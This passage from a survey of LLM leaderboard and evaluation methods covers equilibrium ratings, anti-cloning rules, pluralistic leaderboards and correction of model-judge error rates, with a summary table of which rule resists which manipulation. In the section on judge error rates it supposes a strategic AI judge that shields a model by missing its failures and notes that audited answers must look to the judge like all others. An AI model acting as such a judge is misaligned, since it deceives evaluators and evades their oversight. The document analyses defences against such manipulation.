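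The team tested this with 17 models and 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen far down the ordinary Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500 copies. The guarantee covers only exact copies. With near copies, the rankings got worse gradually.

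This approach needs far more data than an arena collects. The 17 models form 136 pairs, so collecting eight verdicts per pair on each of 500 prompts required 544,000 in total. Liu and colleagues got these verdicts from a model judge, which they acknowledge may have favored its own answers. The ratings also depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the best models, so false verdicts on those prompts would probably do more harm than they would if all prompts counted equally.

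In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that a related method, which is easier to compute, gives the same protection. They could not apply it to Arena's data, because each prompt there has answers from only two models. On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, the method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o joint first, because each was strong on different tasks.

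These proofs assume that a copy gets exactly the same results as the original. On an arena, each copy receives its own votes, so a provider can still benefit from one copy's good luck. You-Rank-We-Rank addresses this problem. Hays and colleagues compare the rule with a method used at ICML, a machine learning conference, which asks authors to rank their own papers and in effect averages conflicting scores.

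Averaging conflicting scores would still reward cloning. In the earlier example of two copies scoring 1480 and 1495, You-Rank-We-Rank gives the provider the score of the copy it ranked first. If the site instead averaged the two scores when they contradicted the provider's ranking, a provider that guessed wrong would get 1487.5 rather than 1480, and submitting the second copy would raise its score by almost 4 points on average.

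### Leaderboards for users who disagree

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) question in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* whether a ranking should represent an average voter. In their example, 60% of users rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry scores put the models in the majority's order, so the top three are the three the minority likes least.

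A different group of users could produce the same vote totals for every pair while each of them has a favorite in the top three. The totals therefore aren't enough to determine whether the ranking leaves anyone out. That requires a record of which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues call a top k stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k. The top three in the example is not stable, because 40% of users prefer F to all three, which is above the 33% limit. Their method builds a ranking in rounds, and each round searches for models that suit users whom the earlier choices served badly.

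For a top-k list, the new method provably limits the share of users who prefer an excluded model to a fixed multiple of 1/k. For the full ranking that multiple is about 64, so the limit for a top 20 is about 320% of users, which guarantees nothing. The results were more encouraging in simulations with 20 models and user tastes modeled on Arena's prompt categories. Both versions of the new method passed the test at every cutoff, while the Bradley-Terry ranking failed at the top five, and also at the top four when users within a category largely agreed.

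The method needs several consistent votes from each user, on pairs the site chooses as it goes along, but the average Arena user casts only a few.

This rule may also help a campaign of false votes, because a stable top ten must include any model that more than 10% of users put first, even if everyone else dislikes it. The rule is meant to represent real minorities, but it applies equally to a batch of fake accounts.

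### Similar models and the single score

The single score would have another weakness even if every voter had the same tastes. Bakshi and colleagues examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the stronger of two related models tends to win more often than Bradley-Terry scores predict. For example, results against other models imply that Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 direct votes, excluding ties.

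The effect multiplied the gap between two scores by 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A likely reason is that similar answers share most of their strengths and faults, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. The multipliers shrink to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 if a tie counts as half a win for each model, as it does on Arena.

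A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it would do little to stop a manipulator who wants a higher rank. It also matters little for exact clones, because it multiplies the gap between two models' scores, and clones' scores should be equal.

The finding is more useful for detecting false votes. The result for the two Llama models is about eight standard errors from the Bradley-Terry prediction, so a site that treated every large departure as tampering would investigate thousands of honest votes. Including the multipliers in its tests could reduce these false alarms.

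### Allowing for a judge's error rate

When a model judge supplies the verdicts, a developer can estimate how often it is wrong and correct the total. Suppose the developer wants to know what share θ of a model's answers are failures. If the judge flags a share t of the real failures and a share f of the good answers, then

share of answers flagged = θ × t + (1 − θ) × f

Suppose the judge flags 24% of all answers. If it flags 80% of failures (t) and 10% of acceptable answers (f), the true failure rate is 20%. But the developer can only estimate t and f from answers that people have also checked, and if there are few of these, the corrected failure rate can be far off. For example, if f were really 18%, the true failure rate would be about 10%.

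*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates all three numbers together but keeps t and f within plausible limits. Suppose people check 50 answers, and the judge catches 8 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags 4 of the 40 good answers. The method would then restrict t to between about 60% and 88%, and f to between about 7% and 18%. More human labels would narrow both ranges.

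In tests on artificial and real data, this method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. If the true error rates fall outside the limits, the estimate will be biased.

Shen and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are constant, but a strategic judge may vary them. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time and the judge protects it by catching only 40% of its failures, while wrongly flagging 10% of its good answers. The judge will then flag 16% of the model's answers, and a correction that assumes it catches 80% of failures will estimate the failure rate at about 9%. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting human labels for the same model they are evaluating. But as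 with audits of debate judges, the labeled answers must look to the judge like all the others.

### Publishing one voter's ranking

The surest way for a site to remove the incentive to misreport is to draw one voter at random and publish that person's ranking. Your report matters only if you are drawn, and then the site publishes exactly what you submitted, so you gain nothing by submitting a ranking you don't believe. Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance shows that few other rules are strategyproof and also respect unanimous preferences.

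A ranking taken from one randomly drawn user would be a poor guide to choosing a model, because it would reflect one person's taste and could change completely with the next draw. Few Arena users have compared enough models to rank even ten of them, let alone 300. Drawing a user at random also wouldn't stop someone with many accounts, since a person who controls 1% of the accounts would decide the whole leaderboard 1% of the time.

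The site could make the result steadier by publishing the share of voters who put each model first. But that is plurality voting, and supporters of a model with no chance of winning would again have a reason to vote for a different one.

### Which rule helps against which threat

In this table, "proof" means a mathematical result or counterexample, "simulation" means a test on recorded or artificial data, and "untested" means neither.

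| Rule | False votes | Added entries | Skewed prompts | Biased judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Kemeny–Young | Proof: lying can still pay | Proof: a model that beats every rival stays first | Untested | Untested |
| Maximal lottery | Proof: lying can still pay | Proof: exact copies don't affect other models | Proof: a small shift can change the result | Untested |
| Robust lottery | Untested | Proof: copies and weaker variants don't affect other models | Proof: protects against shifts between chosen groups | Untested |
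| Harmonic weighting, β = 0.75 | Untested on real votes | Simulation: largest rise 8 places instead of 15, average slightly higher | Untested | Untested |
| Equal weight for prompt groups | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Equilibrium ratings | Untested | Proof: exact copies have no effect | Proof and simulation: repeated prompts have no effect | Untested |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | Untested | Proof and simulation: cloning gains almost nothing | Untested | Untested |
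| Pluralistic leaderboard | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Limits on judges' error rates | Untested | Untested | Untested | Simulation: corrects steady errors, untested on strategic ones |
| One random voter's ranking | Proof: lying never pays, but extra accounts help | Proof: no effect on the order of other models | Untested | Untested |
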